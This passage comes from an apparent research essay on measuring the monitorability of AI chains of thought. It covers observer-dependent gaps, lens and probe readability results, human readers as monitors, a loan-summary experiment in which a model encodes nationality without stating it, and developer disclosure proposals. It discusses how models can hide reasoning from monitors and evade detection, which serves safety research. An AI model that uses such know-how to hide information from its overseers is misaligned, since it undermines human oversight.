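- A positive gap shows that the Sentinel is missing something, but doesn't show whether the model hid it on purpose or the Sentinel is just less capable. Testing Sentinels of different strengths helps to separate these explanations.
- The auditor needs a question with known answers. If it has nothing to do with the hidden content, the gap will be close to zero.
- The text must affect the Receiver's answers during the test. A message that matters only later will go unnoticed.
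- Prompting may not bring out an observer's full ability. Underestimating the Sentinel makes the gap too large, and underestimating the Receiver, which could deliberately do badly, makes it too small.

A further problem arises when the two observers differ in general ability. In one experiment, a small Sentinel gained more from lightly encoded reasoning than the Receiver did, because it started out worse at the task. The gap was therefore negative even though some of the text was in code.

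### The best of several observers

A developer who doesn't want to define a class of observers can test several and report the best result. That result has been demonstrated and doesn't depend on the blind spots of a single tool. Ferrara's introspection framework similarly requires a model's self-report to beat the best of three outside observers.

But observers with similar scores can succeed on different cases. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for correct answers inside models that were about to give wrong ones. They asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters short factual questions, such as where a person was born, and kept the cases where the first token of the right answer was not the model's top choice. They counted the right answer as readable if its first token scored higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight wrong answers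 of the same type.

They used three ways of reading the activations: the logit lens, a tuned lens and a trained probe. As a control, they trained another probe on random labels. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Probe | Control probe | All three readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.0% | 42.5% | 30.2% | 12.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.8% | 41.5% | 27.2% | 13.3% | 14.9% |
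| Qwen2.5 3B | 23.2% | 33.3% | 30.8% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5% | 41.7% | 30.6% | 10.0% | 16.0% |

All three readers beat the control in every model, and their success rates are broadly similar, but they often succeed on different answers. Ruscio and Thompson measured the overlap between the logit lens and the tuned lens as the number of answers both could read divided by the number at least one could read. The overlap ranged from 0.36 to 0.59 across the eight models. If each lens could read 100 answers, 53 to 74 of them would be the same. All three readers succeeded together on only 9.8% to 16.0% of the wrong answers.

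On Llama 3.1 8B, all three readers still agree on 13.4% of cases, more than the roughly 4.6% expected if they succeeded independently. This suggests they are partly detecting the same thing, but the claim that "42% of these answers are readable" depends on the reader as well as the model. A second team checking one of those answers with a different reader may well find nothing. Ruscio and Thompson therefore describe an answer as readable only under a named reader.

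The best result also depends on which observers were tested. Adding another observer can raise it even if the model and its text stay the same. Some of the rise may be luck, particularly if a case counts as readable whenever any observer succeeds. An observer guessing among nine candidates would be right 11% of the time. If ten such observers guessed independently, at least one would be right in 69% of cases. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the best observer on one set of cases and reporting its score on another.

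### A human reader

If the purpose of monitoring is to let people understand what a model is doing, a person is the obvious observer to name. People's reading ability also changes much more slowly than that of language models, so scores from different years should be easier to compare. Anwar and colleagues similarly suggest using human readers as the Sentinel in the steganographic gap, which would then measure how much useful information a text contains that people can't recover.

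Emmons and colleagues chose a human reader as the observer for their legibility and coverage scores. They grade chains of thought only on questions that are hard enough to require written reasoning and that the model answers correctly. When the model answers incorrectly, its chain of thought may be confused because the model was confused. A chain can get full marks even if it wanders or contradicts itself, as long as a reader could find all the necessary steps. On multiple-choice questions, a model that says it guessed gets full marks for coverage, since it had no other reasoning to report.

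They applied the scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, to five models from 2025. Legibility ranged from 97.3 (Qwen3 235B) to 99.9 (Gemini 2.5 Flash), and coverage from 95.3 (Qwen3) to 99.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). No chain of thought scored below the middle of the legibility scale.

However, a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded whether a person could follow the reasoning. Emmons and colleagues tested it on versions of a chemistry solution that they had damaged by hand, and its grades matched their expectations. When they encoded the text, mixed languages or deleted steps in a larger set, the relevant scores dropped. A second grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave similar results. These checks show that the grader detects obvious damage. They are weaker evidence that its grades match those of human readers on the subtler differences between real chains of thought, especially when nearly every score is close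 to the maximum.

Emmons and colleagues treat human readability as a lower bound on monitorability in general. The bound holds for the best available observer if people are among the candidates, but not for every AI monitor. The jury of OpenAI models described earlier accepted a false claim about computer memory that a knowledgeable person could have rejected. A developer therefore can't assume that its monitor does at least as well as a human reader.

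Relying on people alone can also understate monitorability. In Brauer's experiments, nobody could read the intermediate results behind a row of dots, but the logit lens often revealed them. A claim about human readers would be correct in that case but would omit the method that often recovers the information.

### Why one success counts for more than one failure

Xu and colleagues prove that if a text is independent of the target, the usable information is zero for every class of observers. So if one observer reliably predicts the target better with the text than without it, the text must contain information about the target, however many other observers have failed.

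The success has to hold on new cases and not be due to luck. Even then, it does not show how the information got there. Ferreira's probes, for example, may have picked up the difficulty of the question instead of the influence of the hint. The activations would still contain information that helps predict the hint's influence, but perhaps no trace of the influence itself.

When an observer fails to find hidden information in a model's outputs, the information may be missing, or the observer may lack a key, have too few examples or have asked the wrong question. In subliminal learning, for instance, a prompted classifier can fail to detect any sign of a preference in a list of numbers, even though a student model trained on them learns that preference.

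An experiment by Anwar and colleagues shows that two capable observers can both miss information in a text they partly understand. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them, using data in which English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. The model learned to write negative summaries for the English and positive ones for the Welsh without mentioning nationality. When asked to infer the applicants' nationality, neither this model nor an untrained copy did any better with the summaries than without them.

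Yet both models could use the summaries to predict the loan decision with about 88% accuracy. Since the decision depended entirely on nationality, anyone who knew the rule could have inferred nationality fairly well from the predicted decision. The summaries therefore contained information about nationality that the models failed to use for the question they were asked.

To show that information is absent, researchers need an argument about how the text was produced. If the experimenter chooses a fixed row of dots before the model runs, the dots can't reveal anything about the model's reasoning. Mutual information is the right measure in this case because the claim covers every observer. Without such an argument, researchers can only report that certain observers failed or, with enough data, that every observer in a simple class would fail.

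### What developers are asked to disclose

Two recent proposals ask AI developers to publish evidence about monitorability. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, list five conditions for monitoring to work. The model must need its chain of thought for complex reasoning, the text must be readable, it must reflect the actual computation, a monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the text must add something to watching the model's actions. They ask developers for evidence on each condition:

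| Requested disclosure | Observer named? |
|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning, plus details of the model's architecture | Qualified third parties get access, but the proposal doesn't say which monitors they should use |
| Naturalness: average legibility from 0 to 4 | Yes: a person with the user's language skills, represented by a language model calibrated against human ratings |
| Faithfulness: scores on several types of test | No |
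| Detection: share of harmful behaviours that evade monitoring | The developer's monitoring system, with no particular model specified |
| Uplift: monitoring results from actions, reasoning and both | No, but it specifies what the monitor reads |

They also audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and judged that all three fully disclose uplift and partly disclose the other four items. Even the uplift figures are hard to compare because the developers use different tasks, conditions and metrics.

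Hewitt and colleagues' work on probes gives a good reason for requesting three uplift results. Suppose a monitor given only actions catches 60 of 100 acts of sabotage, and one given only the reasoning catches the other 40. Subtracting the first result from the second gives −20, which suggests that the reasoning has negative value. But a monitor given both could catch all 100, so the reasoning adds 40. Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this when they measured part-of-speech information in two layers of ELMo, an early language model. Part of the apparent difference between the layers disappeared when both probes were also given the original word vectors.

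Davies and Bearman avoid prescribing particular tests, partly because developers might optimise for them. That is a sensible reason not to require every developer to use the same monitor, but a much weaker reason to let a developer omit which monitor it used. Davies and Bearman also ask developers to explain important differences between the monitoring setup tested and the one used in practice, which would reveal some information about the monitor.

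*Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, focuses on designs that let a model do more reasoning without writing it down. Redwood wants developers to report *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation without an interpretable intermediate step. The reports would cover internal models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, and an outside party would verify the figures.

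This measure depends on the model's architecture, but it still needs an observer, because someone has to decide which intermediate steps count as interpretable. DiffusionGemma's figure depended almost entirely on that decision.

Redwood Research also asks developers to share their other evidence about monitorability and have outside experts review it, for example every six months. It wants them to publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability. Its suggested stress tests include asking or training a model to do something harmful without a monitor noticing. Another test checks how obvious real misbehaviour is to a "weak trusted monitor" that reads the chain of thought. Redwood gives the type of observer here, but not which model to use or how weak it should be.

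Details about the observer matter most for tracking changes over time. If a developer's monitor catches 80% of misconduct in one model and a stronger monitor catches 80% in the next, the published score will be the same, although the newer model's reasoning may be considerably harder to read. To find out, the developer would have to run the old monitor on the new model too, and outsiders could ask for that only if they knew the monitor had changed.
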